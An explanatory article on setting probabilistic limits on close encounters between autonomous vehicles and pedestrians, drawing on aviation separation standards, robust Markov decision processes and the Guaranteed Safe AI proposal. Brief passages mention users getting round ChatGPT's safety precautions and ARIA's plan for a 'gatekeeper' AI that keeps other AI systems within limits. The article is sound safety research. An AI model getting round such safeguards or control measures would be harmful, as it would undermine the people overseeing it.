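# Probabilistic safety thresholds for autonomous vehicles: setting an accepted limit on the likelihood of close encounters

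## What a probability bound on close encounters says

A probabilistic safety threshold for an autonomous vehicle is an upper limit on how likely the vehicle is to come dangerously close to another road user. The simplest case is a pedestrian crossing. As a driverless car approaches, a pedestrian at the kerb may wait, walk out at a steady pace, run, or start across and step back on seeing the car. The car's maker cannot know which the pedestrian will do, so it guarantees that for every human response in a stated set, the probability of a close encounter per crossing is at most θ. Someone has to choose the value of θ, for instance one in a million.

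A human response is everything the pedestrian does during the encounter, including reactions to the car. A close encounter occurs when the car comes nearer to the pedestrian than a stated limit, in distance or time, whether or not it hits them. The probability bound must hold for every human response, whether the pedestrian runs or waits, so a maker cannot meet it by showing that pedestrians rarely run.

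The guarantee depends on five choices: the distance that counts as too close, the set of responses it covers, the limit θ, the unit of exposure (whether the probability is per crossing, hour or mile, for example), and the evidence that the car stays under the limit, which can be a mathematical proof, a driving record or a combination of the two. A guarantee is much weaker if its set of responses leaves out a child chasing a ball. The choices have to be made in roughly this order, because a limit is meaningless until the event is defined, and no test can show that a car meets a limit that hasn't been set.

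The same limit can look strict or lax depending on the unit of exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that the car meets 20 such crossings an hour and that θ is one in a million per crossing. That allows, on average, at most 20 close encounters in a million hours, or one in 50,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 of these cars, each on the road for ten hours a day, drives 50,000 hours in five days, so the limit allows the fleet up to one close encounter every five days on average.

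### Terms

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving within its stated conditions. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's guide to new global rules, quotes a similar United Nations definition, which describes hardware and software "capable of continuously performing the entire Dynamic Driving Task". That task includes seeing the road, deciding, planning a path and steering, but not choosing the destination or the route.

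The stated conditions, which engineers usually call the "operational design domain", are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which a regulator or maker has approved the system. A bound on close encounters holds only under these conditions. If the system is approved only for dry city streets by day, the bound gives a passenger no assurance about a snowy night.

A failure probability describes the car, while confidence describes how strongly the evidence supports a claim about the car. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI safety, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver having to step in. The paper says its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. If the true rate were exactly one failure per million miles, the car would still complete a million miles without a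 failure about 37% of the time, by luck. The clean record therefore supports the claim with only about 63% confidence. Three million miles without a failure would raise the confidence to 95% for the same claimed failure rate. Anyone who quotes a bound from driving data should give both the failure rate and the confidence.

More miles do not remove all the uncertainty, though. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. The data from the million miles would then no longer represent current driving conditions.

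### Why the number cannot be zero

Other people cause some crashes that no driving software can prevent, such as when a van runs into the back of an automated car waiting at a red light. At the crossing, a car travelling at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) and braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about seven metres to stop even if it starts braking at once. If a pedestrian steps out five metres ahead, it cannot stop in time. The car could approach every occupied kerb slowly enough to stop for anything, but few people would want to ride in it. If it doesn't, either the set of responses has to leave out the pedestrian's last-moment step or θ has to be close to one.

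Excluding the impossible cases still does not make the probability of a close encounter zero. A camera can miss someone in dark clothing, a brake can fail, and the road can be more slippery than it looks. A maker can reduce these chances but cannot honestly promise that they are zero.

Regulators have reached a similar position in words. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. As AUTOCRYPT summarises them, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and must prevent harm that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Much like the stated set in the crossing guarantee, the words "foreseeable" and "preventable" limit what the car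 is responsible for. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), makers must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that their systems meet the requirements. The rules are not yet binding everywhere. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave the countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement six months to object. After that, the draft regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries have objected.

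A limit on close encounters is easier to test than a limit on deaths. Deaths are so rare per mile that a test fleet can drive for a very long time and learn little about them. Close encounters happen more often, so evidence about them builds up faster, and engineers can measure them by distance and time. They can also reveal a dangerous car before it has hurt anybody.

The drawback of bounding close encounters is that they are only a proxy for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that any proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop doing so once a system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, a car could keep its distance from every pedestrian by braking so violently that it injures its own passengers. A bound on close encounters therefore seems best treated as one requirement among several.

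### Guaranteed Safe AI

One of the clearest sources for the crossing guarantee is the same AI safety paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. The group, which included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, was mostly concerned with AI far more capable than driving software. They objected that developers rely on testing, which can find failures but puts no limit on the failures that testers missed. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Older branches of engineering went through something like this. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and it took a deeper theory of structures to bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

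The proposed alternative, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. At the crossing, the world model describes the car, the road and the pedestrian, the specification is the limit θ on close encounters, and the verifier is whatever program or procedure establishes that the limit holds.

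Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 and above as strong. Ad hoc testing is level 1. A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which the crossing guarantee requires, is level 9. A proof short enough for people to read and check is level 10.

The word "every" comes from how they handle people. They suggest that a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would amount to a general artificial intelligence that nobody could inspect. So the world model can list a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must check the specification against every behaviour on the list. This suits pedestrians well, because someone only has to decide whether running into the road belongs in the set, not estimate how often people do it. The result doesn't cover behaviour outside the set.

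The bound is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the proved property holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the crossing example, again with invented figures, suppose the encounter lasts eight seconds and the model moves forward in tenths of a second, which gives 80 steps. If the chance of model error is at most one in a million per step, the chance of an error somewhere in the crossing could be about 80 in a million, or 80 times a θ of one in a million. Even a flawless proof could not then guarantee that the real crossing stays within θ, because the model of the street is too uncertain.

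Critics of the approach say that the world is too complicated to model well enough, and the arithmetic partly supports them. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the result can include the model's uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which modeling at least makes explicit so that others can challenge them. The second reply is a good reason to build the model, but it does not show that the model will be accurate to one part in a million, which is the harder requirement for a car.

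Safety is easier to specify for driving than for most uses of AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can specify it for an autonomous vehicle as a whole even where they cannot specify it for the parts. For example, nobody can define exactly what it means for software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but the distance between a car and a pedestrian is easy to define.

They also sketch what a guaranteed safe vehicle would involve. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority. A rule can be a quantity to keep low, a condition that must hold over time, or a limit on a probability, so the crossing guarantee could be one of these rules. The world model covers the vehicle's own components, other road users and their behaviour, the road layout, the time of day and the weather. Experts write some of it and software learns the rest from data. While the car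 drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they fail, a backup system takes over with a smaller core of safety rules, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. This outline includes no threshold or list of pedestrian behaviours, and it leaves open how to carry out the verification.

The paper's definition of a guaranteed safe system does set a condition on the threshold θ, since it requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", ideally ones reached through collective deliberation. On this view, the value of θ is a public decision and can't be derived through engineering.

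### What became of the programme

David Dalrymple was meanwhile putting the same ideas into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of the programme of that name, Dalrymple (2024) asked for "a probabilistic guarantee that universally quantifies over an infinite family" of plausible starting conditions. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. Dalrymple also planned to fund two to four teams of social scientists, whose work would include how people should set acceptable risk thresholds.

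The work extended to cars with a £460,000 grant, which the University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) announced in April 2025. The project, SAFER-ADS, aimed to study in simulation how the most advanced AI models could be used safely in a full automated driving system, and to build a safety case that fits existing automotive standards.

The programme then changed direction. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Paying a team to develop abilities that would soon arrive anyway no longer seemed worthwhile, so ARIA stopped the selection just before applications closed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, moved the £18 million set aside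 for that work into software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She said the programme also changed because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now puts cybersecurity first. Its current page lists eight projects that share £22 million, out of a total budget of £59 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical things, as it does in a car. Existing projects in that area run to their scheduled end.

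This deprives automated driving of money and a possible demonstration, but it is not mainly a judgment on the method. Proof tools built for software may well carry over to vehicles, although these, unlike firewalls, operate among pedestrians. Ammann kept the work on how affected groups deliberate over acceptable risk and still lists transport among the areas to move into as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

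## Defining a close encounter

Limiting the likelihood of close encounters requires a measurable rule for which encounters count as close. Engineers mostly choose among four measures: the smallest distance between road users, the time left before a collision, the time by which two road users miss each other, and the braking needed to stop. The same encounter can be close by one measure and not by another. All the crossing figures in this section are illustrative.

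### Four measures

The minimum distance is the smallest gap between the outlines of the car and the person during the encounter. If a car's mirror passes 0.8 metres from a pedestrian's elbow, the minimum distance is 0.8 metres, whatever the car's speed.

Time to collision is the time left before two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. The measure goes back to a 1972 paper by John Hayward. For a person standing in the car's path it is d/v, the distance divided by the car's speed, so a car 20 metres away at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. If the projected paths never meet at the same moment, time to collision is undefined. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) criticises such measures for deriving risk from an assumption about motion. Pedestrians can break that assumption by stopping, turning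 round or starting to run.

Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot (t₁) and another reaching it (t₂), or t₂ − t₁. If the pedestrian steps out of the car's path three seconds into the encounter and the car reaches that spot at 4.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Calculating it requires no forecast, but it is defined only if both road users pass through the same spot.

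Required braking is the steady deceleration that would stop the car just short of the person, v²/(2d), where v is the car's speed and d is its distance from the person. At 10 metres a second and 20 metres away, that is 2.5 metres per second squared. For the pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead, it is 10, but the car's brakes can manage only 7. Since d is speed multiplied by time to collision, required braking also equals v/(2 × time to collision). With one second left, a car travelling at 10 metres a second can stop in time because it needs only 5 metres per second squared, but a car travelling at 20 metres a second needs 10 and can't. A limit on time to collision alone would rate the two cars as equally safe.

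The table applies the measures to four encounters.

| Encounter | Minimum distance | Lowest time to collision | Post-encroachment time | Highest required braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pass: car at 1 m/s passes a pedestrian at the kerb | 0.5 m | none | none | 0 |
| Fast pass: car at 20 m/s passes a pedestrian at the kerb | 2 m | none | none | 0 |
| Crossing ahead: pedestrian walks across, car holds 10 m/s | 1.8 m | none | 1.2 s | 0 |
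| Ordinary stop: car brakes from 10 m/s for a person standing in its lane | 2 m | 1.2 s | none | 2.5 m/s² |

By distance, the slow pass is the worst of the four. But if the pedestrian lurched towards the car, it could stop within about 60 cm, allowing half a second to react. In the fast pass, if the pedestrian stepped towards the road at 1.5 metres a second when the car was 27 metres away, the car would still be doing about 13 metres a second (46 km/h) when it hit them, even with the same reaction time and full braking. The fast pass raises no concern on the other three measures, because the pedestrian stayed put and the paths never crossed.

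The ordinary stop shows the opposite error. The car brakes at a moderate 2.8 metres per second squared and halts two metres short of the person. When it is four metres away, it is still moving at 3.3 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. A limit of 1.5 seconds would count this as a close encounter. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), many events with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers disagree about which values signal danger, except for very low ones.

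### Speed and the person exposed

The fast pass is more dangerous than the slow one because the car needs far more room to stop and a collision would do far more harm, since energy grows with the square of speed. A sensible limit must therefore widen as the car goes faster. In Christer Hydén's 1987 thesis on the Swedish Traffic Conflicts Technique, the seriousness of a conflict depends on both the time left and the speed. The safe distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for automated driving, also grow with speed.

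The distance limit should also depend on who is at risk. Cars in opposite lanes routinely pass within a metre or so of each other, so a two-metre limit would count many ordinary passes as close encounters. Pedestrians need a larger limit because they have no bodywork or seat belt to protect them and can change direction in a single step. Small children are also harder to see.

For the crossing, a maker might count a close encounter with a pedestrian if the sideways gap falls below 0.3 metres plus the distance the car travels in a tenth of a second, or if the required braking exceeds 5 metres per second squared. The gap limit is 0.4 metres at 1 metre per second and 2.3 metres at 20 metres per second, so the slow pass does not count but the fast one does. The ordinary stop meets neither condition, while the case of the pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead meets the braking condition.

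### Limits that a car can meet without being safer

A distance limit of two metres permits a car to pass at 2.01 metres at any speed. Post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, can increase when a car speeds up. Suppose a pedestrian will reach the car's lane in 2.5 seconds and the car, 4.5 metres long, is 20 metres away. At 10 metres a second, its rear bumper clears the spot 0.05 seconds before the pedestrian gets there. At 15 metres a second, the margin is almost 0.9 seconds. Software tuned to lengthen post-encroachment time could therefore do so by speeding up to pass in front of pedestrians.

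A fleet could also keep its count of close encounters low by never slowing for anyone at the kerb, so that pedestrians gave up trying to cross. A bound that must hold for every human response partly prevents this, because it must also hold when a pedestrian steps out anyway.

A yes-or-no limit counts minor and severe breaches the same. Drone research partly addresses this with a score called the penetration integral, which adds up how far and for how long one aircraft intrudes into the protected space around another. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) treats a score below 2 as momentary and harmless and a score above 10 as significant. A vehicle maker could report a similar score alongside the number of breaches without changing the accepted limit on their likelihood.

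Definitions of a close encounter also differ in how they handle measurement error. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (Vinogradov, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) enlarges the protected space around a drone to allow for errors in its reported position and for how far it moves between reports. *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues) keeps the volume fixed and accounts for the errors when assessing safety. A fixed volume seems better for a published bound. If the volume grew with sensor error, a close encounter would be defined differently for a car with worse cameras, and nobody could compare two makers' figures.

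### Near mid-air collision

Aviation has had a definition of a close encounter for decades. Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. These distances define a flat cylinder around one aircraft that the other must not enter.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a group to study near misses at the end of the 1960s. Vinogradov and colleagues recount that it relied on pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses from 1968. The group settled on a threshold of 500 feet in any direction, and called a near miss "critical" if chance, rather than the pilot's actions, had prevented a collision. In 1979 an FAA task force tightened the critical category to 100 feet. In December 1983 a safety study for TCAS, the collision-alert system on airliners, combined the two figures into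 the cylinder. Weinert and colleagues report that the size of the aircraft due to carry TCAS was a main consideration and the rounding of altimeter readings a minor one. They found no technical reason for making the cylinder five times as wide as it is high. Other engineers used 250 feet in 1970 and, for helicopters, 1,000 feet in 1985.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that the cylinder lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point instead of modeling its shape. However, the cylinder doesn't account for speed, so the same limit applies to two light aircraft at 100 knots and two large cargo jets at 30,000 feet.

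Engineers traditionally assume at most one collision for every ten near mid-air collisions, though later modelling put the chance lower. Weinert and colleagues worked backwards from the one-in-ten figure to a volume for drones with wingspans up to 25 feet. The smallest volume they considered, 50 feet by 15 feet, is just wide enough for two of the largest such drones wingtip to wingtip. With a mix of drones weighted towards small ones, about 10% of entries into this volume led to a collision. Experts from the two laboratories and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, discussed the candidates in February 2020 without an FAA representative. According to the paper, the 10% was a decision by experts that still needed validation.

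### Well clear

American flight rules require pilots to stay "well clear" of other aircraft but do not specify a distance. Pilots can judge it by eye, but a drone needs a numerical limit. Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011), in *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*, proposed putting the boundary where the risk of collision first becomes unacceptable. The distance is then derived from a chosen probability of collision.

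A government science and research panel on drones coordinated the work, which NASA, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory carried out. Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015) report in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria* that the panel adjusted two candidate limits until each carried a 1.5% risk of a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft took avoiding action. The same probability produced two different limits: one used 6,000 feet horizontally, 30 seconds and 475 feet vertically, and the other used 4,000 feet, 35 seconds and 700 feet. A third version cut the vertical limit from 700 feet to 450 because controllers accept 500 feet between some aircraft. Cone, Wu and Lee explain in *Detect-and-Avoid Alerting Performance for High-Speed UAS and Non-Cooperative Aircraft* that a higher vertical limit could set off alarms about traffic that was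 already properly separated.

The third version became the standard after comments from the FAA and from a committee of RTCA, the body that drafts American aviation standards. Thipphavong, Cone and Lee (2017), in *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, give the definition. A drone loses well clear when three things are true at once:

- the aircraft are within 450 feet vertically;
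- on their present courses they would pass within 4,000 feet horizontally;
- a modified time to closest approach is 35 seconds or less.

The modified time is (r² − D²)/(r × c), where r is the horizontal distance, c is the closing speed and D is 4,000 feet. Within 4,000 feet, it is zero. Without D, two aircraft flying side by side and slowly drifting together would seem to have minutes to spare, although one turn could bring them together in seconds. The boundary also depends on closing speed. For aircraft closing head-on, it is about 11,900 feet away at 300 feet a second and about 7,400 feet away at 150 feet a second.

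The designers based the limit on risk, but they also wanted a drone's alerts to come before any TCAS alert in the other cockpit, so that nobody would receive contradictory instructions. According to Wu, Lee and Cone (2019), in *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations*, this lowered the chance of a near mid-air collision after a loss of well clear from 5% to 2.2%. The panel's figure of 1.5% came from an earlier analysis. NASA then proposed four smaller limits for aircraft without transponders, which TCAS cannot detect, all with the same vertical distance of 450 feet.

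| Limit | Horizontal distance | Modified time | Chance of a near mid-air collision if nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted standard | 4,000 ft | 35 s | 2.2% |
| Candidate 1 | 2,000 ft | 15 s | 5% |
| Candidate 2 | 2,200 ft | 0 s | 5% |
| Candidate 3 | 1,500 ft | 15 s | 6.9% |
| Candidate 4 | 2,500 ft | 25 s | 3.7% |

In one set of simulations, 434 encounters ended in a near mid-air collision and 8,120 crossed the boundary of candidate 1, or about 19 for each near collision. Wu and colleagues also report simulations in which the drone used an avoidance system. The system cut near mid-air collisions to between 1.5% and 2.7% of what they would have been without it, with no statistically significant difference between the five limits, but the larger limits made drones stray further from their routes.

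The panel's working figure for small drones near crewed aircraft was 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. *Safe separation defined*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, quotes MITRE engineer Ted Lester as saying that the team ran millions of simulated flights and could then look at "what's an acceptable risk level". A colleague compared the resulting risk to that of nuclear power plants. *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, from the university research project ASSURE, notes that such distances are often based on simulations without avoidance systems, and that nobody had yet assessed them as a whole against right-of-way rules or how pilots behave.

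### From close encounter to death

The chain from a close encounter to a death has three links:

deaths per hour = close encounters per hour × chance that a close encounter becomes a collision × chance that the collision kills

The limit in the crossing example allows one close encounter per 50,000 hours. If one in ten close encounters becomes a collision and one collision in 20 is fatal, the limit allows one collision per 500,000 hours and one fatal collision per ten million hours. The example's fleet of 1,000 cars would have a fatal collision about every 1,000 days.

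*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of product for a car that must brake for stationary objects on a straight road. If there is fewer than one object per 100 km and the car fails to brake in time for fewer than one in 1,000 of them, it has less than one collision per 100,000 km on average. The two estimates can come from separate studies, one of the roads and one of the sensors. If each estimate has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%, so the collision limit holds with at least 95% confidence.

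The aviation figures fit the chain too. Thipphavong and colleagues cite an estimate that drones without avoidance systems would lose well clear about once every 50 flight hours. Multiplying that rate by 2.2% and then by one in ten gives one collision in roughly 23,000 flight hours. This estimate is crude because the three numbers come from different studies, and the one in ten is deliberately pessimistic.

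The likelihood that a crash is fatal depends on who is involved. In *A Method to Compare the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Lisa Gavin of the US Department of Transportation lists 34,439 fatal crashes nationwide in 2016, 2,177,000 that caused injury and 5,065,000 that damaged only property, so about one police-reported crash in 211 was fatal. Adding the government's 2010 estimates of unreported crashes lowers the share to about one in 324. Most of these crashes involved people inside vehicles, and the fatal share would be much higher for pedestrians.

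With a wider distance limit, more encounters count as close, and a smaller share of them end in a collision. An accepted probability θ of one in a million therefore implies a different collision risk under a 50 cm limit than under a two-metre limit, so a θ chosen for one can't be used for the other.

### Whether near events predict crashes

All of this assumes that close encounters and crashes rise and fall together. The best recent test is *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and several universities. It compared hard-braking events recorded through Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as crashes did. In both states, segments with more hard braking had more crashes, after allowing for road type, lanes, ramps and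 bends. One merge between two busy freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and hard braking there was over 70 times the average for California freeways.

But the link was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1.4% more in California. Li and colleagues suggest local traffic, roads and driving habits as possible reasons for the difference. The braking data were also recent, while the crash data went back years. *Simulating the Unseen* similarly concludes that near-miss measures in general are reliable for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for absolute risk. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) adds that near-miss counts alone do not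 give the chance of a crash, which researchers estimate using extreme value theory to extrapolate from near misses to collisions.

The study also compared roads, but setting a safety bound requires comparing drivers. A bad junction makes everyone brake hard and crash more often. A car that has half as many close encounters as a human driver at the same junction won't necessarily have half as many collisions.

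Close encounters are a more doubtful stand-in for crashes when software is driving. Li and colleagues cite two conditions, from earlier work on driver distraction, for trusting near events as a stand-in. They should have causes similar to those of crashes, and the two should often occur together. A person's near miss may begin with a glance away from the road and end with late braking. Software does not get distracted, but it can fail to detect a pedestrian at all, and then there may be no late braking and hardly any near misses before the collision. If, for illustration, one in 100 of a human driver's close encounters ends in a collision and one in 20 of the software's does, the software could have half as many close encounters and still hit two and a half times as many people. Close encounters could also overstate the risk, since a car that measures gaps precisely might pass close to people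 with little danger.

Public data can't yet establish the real ratios between close encounters and collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares automated vehicles with human drivers using the US government's incident reports and its national sample of crashes. Those sources count collisions, but calculating the ratios also requires a count of close encounters from the same vehicles.

The old aviation idea of a critical near miss suggests a way to reduce the problem. If the limit is so tight that only luck decides whether two parties inside it collide, the chance of a collision depends mostly on their size, speed and path, and much less on whether a person or a computer was driving. At the crossing, that could mean counting only cases in which the pedestrian is in the car's path and the car cannot brake hard enough to avoid a collision. Such events would be much rarer than ordinary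 close encounters, so a fleet would need to drive many more miles to show how often they happen.

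## Writing a bound that holds for every human response

A maker that has defined a close encounter can limit its probability in two ways. An average-case bound limits how often close encounters happen across everyone the car meets, so common behaviour counts for more than rare behaviour. A worst-case bound limits the probability for each human response in a stated set, however rare. The same car can meet one bound and fail the other. The crossing figures below are again illustrative, and θ is now 2.5 in a million per crossing.

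### The two forms

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue for the average-case form, which they write in essence as:

E_P[f(s)] < θ

This reads "the expected value of f of s, under the distribution P, is less than theta". Here s is a scenario, one way an encounter can unfold, and P gives how often each scenario occurs. The function f(s) equals 1 if the car fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. E takes the average, so the left-hand side is the failure rate.

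The worst-case form is:

max over h in H of Pr(C | π, h) ≤ θ

This reads "the largest probability of C, given pi and h, over every h in H, is at most theta". C is a close encounter, h is one human response, and H is the stated set of responses. π is the driving policy, the rule that turns the car's sensor readings into steering and braking. Even when h is fixed, the outcome is still partly random because the car's equipment is imperfect.

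### Nondeterminism

The worst-case form assigns no probability to the pedestrian's choice. Dalrymple and colleagues call this way of modelling people "nondeterminism". They use the word as computer scientists do, for a machine that has several possible next steps with no probabilities attached, rather than as a synonym for randomness.

A behaviour on the model's list can itself be random. For example, "hesitates midway" might mean stopping for a random time between one and three seconds. With several people at the kerb, the verifier has to check every combination of behaviours, so five pedestrians with three possible behaviours each make 3⁵ = 243 cases.

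The appendix to their paper builds this into the definition of a world model:

m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

The model m takes a state from S and an action from A, and returns a set of probability distributions over the car's next observation and the next state. Δ stands for "probability distributions over" and 𝒫 for "sets of". At the crossing, the state includes everyone's position and speed, the action might be gentle braking, and the set holds one distribution for each thing the pedestrian might do next. An ordinary probabilistic model is the special case in which the set always contains a single distribution.

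Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA similarly calls for a framework that covers both Bayesian uncertainty, which can be expressed as probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which can't. A model of a crossing needs both, because engineers can estimate how often a brake fails but may have no sound estimate of how often a pedestrian will freeze in the road.

### Three responses at the crossing

Suppose the pedestrian can respond in three ways. The chance of a close encounter is 1 in 100 million if they wait, 1 in 10 million if they walk across, and 1 in 100,000 if they hesitate midway. The table gives these chances per 100 million crossings, and θ is 250 on that scale.

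| Response | Close encounters if everyone did this | Usual share | Contribution | Changed share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Walks | 10 | 9.9% | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Hesitates midway | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 30% | 300 |
| Average | | | 2.9 | | 302 |

With the usual shares, the average chance of a close encounter is 2.9 in 100 million, about 1/86 of the limit θ, so the car passes the average-case bound. It fails the worst-case bound because the chance is 10 in a million, or four times θ, when the pedestrian hesitates.

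If 30% of pedestrians hesitate, the average rises to about 3 in a million and the same car fails both bounds. The average crosses the limit when about 25% of pedestrians hesitate, whereas the worst-case result does not depend on the share who hesitate.

An average therefore applies to one mix of conditions. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply this to the seasons. The same car in the same city can have different failure probabilities in winter and summer, because rain, darkness and dense traffic coincide more often in winter. In their worked example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

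He and colleagues allow for this problem in their condition for a valid proof, which adds the possible error from a wrong distribution to the estimated failure rate before comparing the total with θ. If a maker assumed the usual shares and the changed shares were the true ones, that error alone would be about 3 in a million, more than θ. As a simple method, they suggest bounding the error by the largest gap between the assumed and true distributions, ignoring which scenarios are dangerous. But then the maker would have to know the shares to within a few parts in a million, which is more precise than any survey of pedestrians could be. He and colleagues say tighter methods need more research.

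### One policy for every response

The order of the words in a worst-case guarantee matters. "There is a driving policy that stays within θ for every response" is a much stronger claim than "For every response there is a driving policy that stays within θ", because the second lets the maker fit a different policy to each response, as if the pedestrian's response were known in advance.

Suppose a pedestrian crossing from the right is in the middle of the lane and the car is too close to stop. Steering left avoids someone who steps back but hits someone who walks on. Steering right does the opposite. For each response, some manoeuvre avoids a collision, so the weaker claim is true, but no single manoeuvre works for both.

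A policy is a rule for choosing manoeuvres, so it can react to the pedestrian's movements once the sensors detect them. A car approaching at 5 metres a second needs only a quarter of the braking distance it needs at 10, and it has more time to detect which way the pedestrian goes. A maker can therefore meet the stronger claim by having the car slow down early, which makes the journey longer.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey of models with uncertain probabilities, describes another problem that reverses the order, which is to decide whether some setting of the unknown probabilities makes every policy meet the requirement. At the crossing, a pedestrian who never leaves the kerb might be such a setting, but finding it would not protect pedestrians who behave differently.

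### Pedestrians who react to the car

A human response includes reactions to the car, so h is better thought of as the pedestrian's policy, such as "start crossing if the car slows to walking pace, and stop if it speeds up again".

This is a problem for the average-case form because the distribution P then depends on how the car drives. A car that slows down and then creeps forward could make more people hesitate, so the shares that researchers measured around human drivers might not apply to it. The worst-case form avoids the problem as long as H includes the relevant reactions.

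Robust Markov decision processes formalize this. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action at each step, and known probabilities determine the next state. In the robust version, the probabilities are known only to lie within a set, and an imaginary opponent called "nature" picks the worst of them. In *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025), nature sees the agent's action before it picks.

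Suilen and colleagues show how much that matters with an example in which an agent chooses between two actions, and one unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9 affects their rewards in opposite ways. If nature sees the action before setting the probability, it picks whichever end hurts the agent more, and the agent can expect a reward of 55. If nature must choose without seeing the action, its best choice is 0.5 and the agent can expect 75. Pedestrians can see the car, so a bound that assumes they act without seeing it would be too optimistic.

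Track tests often leave out other drivers' reactions. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a test in which another car cuts in front of the automated one. To make the test easier to stage, they assume that the other driver keeps a constant speed and doesn't react after starting to move across. Passing shows that the automated car can handle those cut-ins, but not that it can handle a driver who changes their mind halfway.

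A modeller must also decide whether a person can switch behaviour during the encounter. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) distinguishes static uncertainty, where the unknown probabilities are fixed once, from dynamic uncertainty, where they can change each time a state recurs. Suilen and colleagues report that the two give the same worst case if the probabilities chosen in one situation never restrict those in another, and if both the vehicle's policy and the choice of probabilities depend only on the current state. People do not quite meet these conditions. Someone who starts crossing slowly with a walking frame will not sprint two seconds later, but a model with free switching allows for this, so its bound is valid but stricter than necessary.

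### Sets of distributions

If the maker has some information about the mix of responses but does not know it exactly, the bound can be required to hold for every mix in a stated set. For example, the maker might not know that exactly 0.1% of pedestrians hesitate but could be confident that fewer than 5% do.

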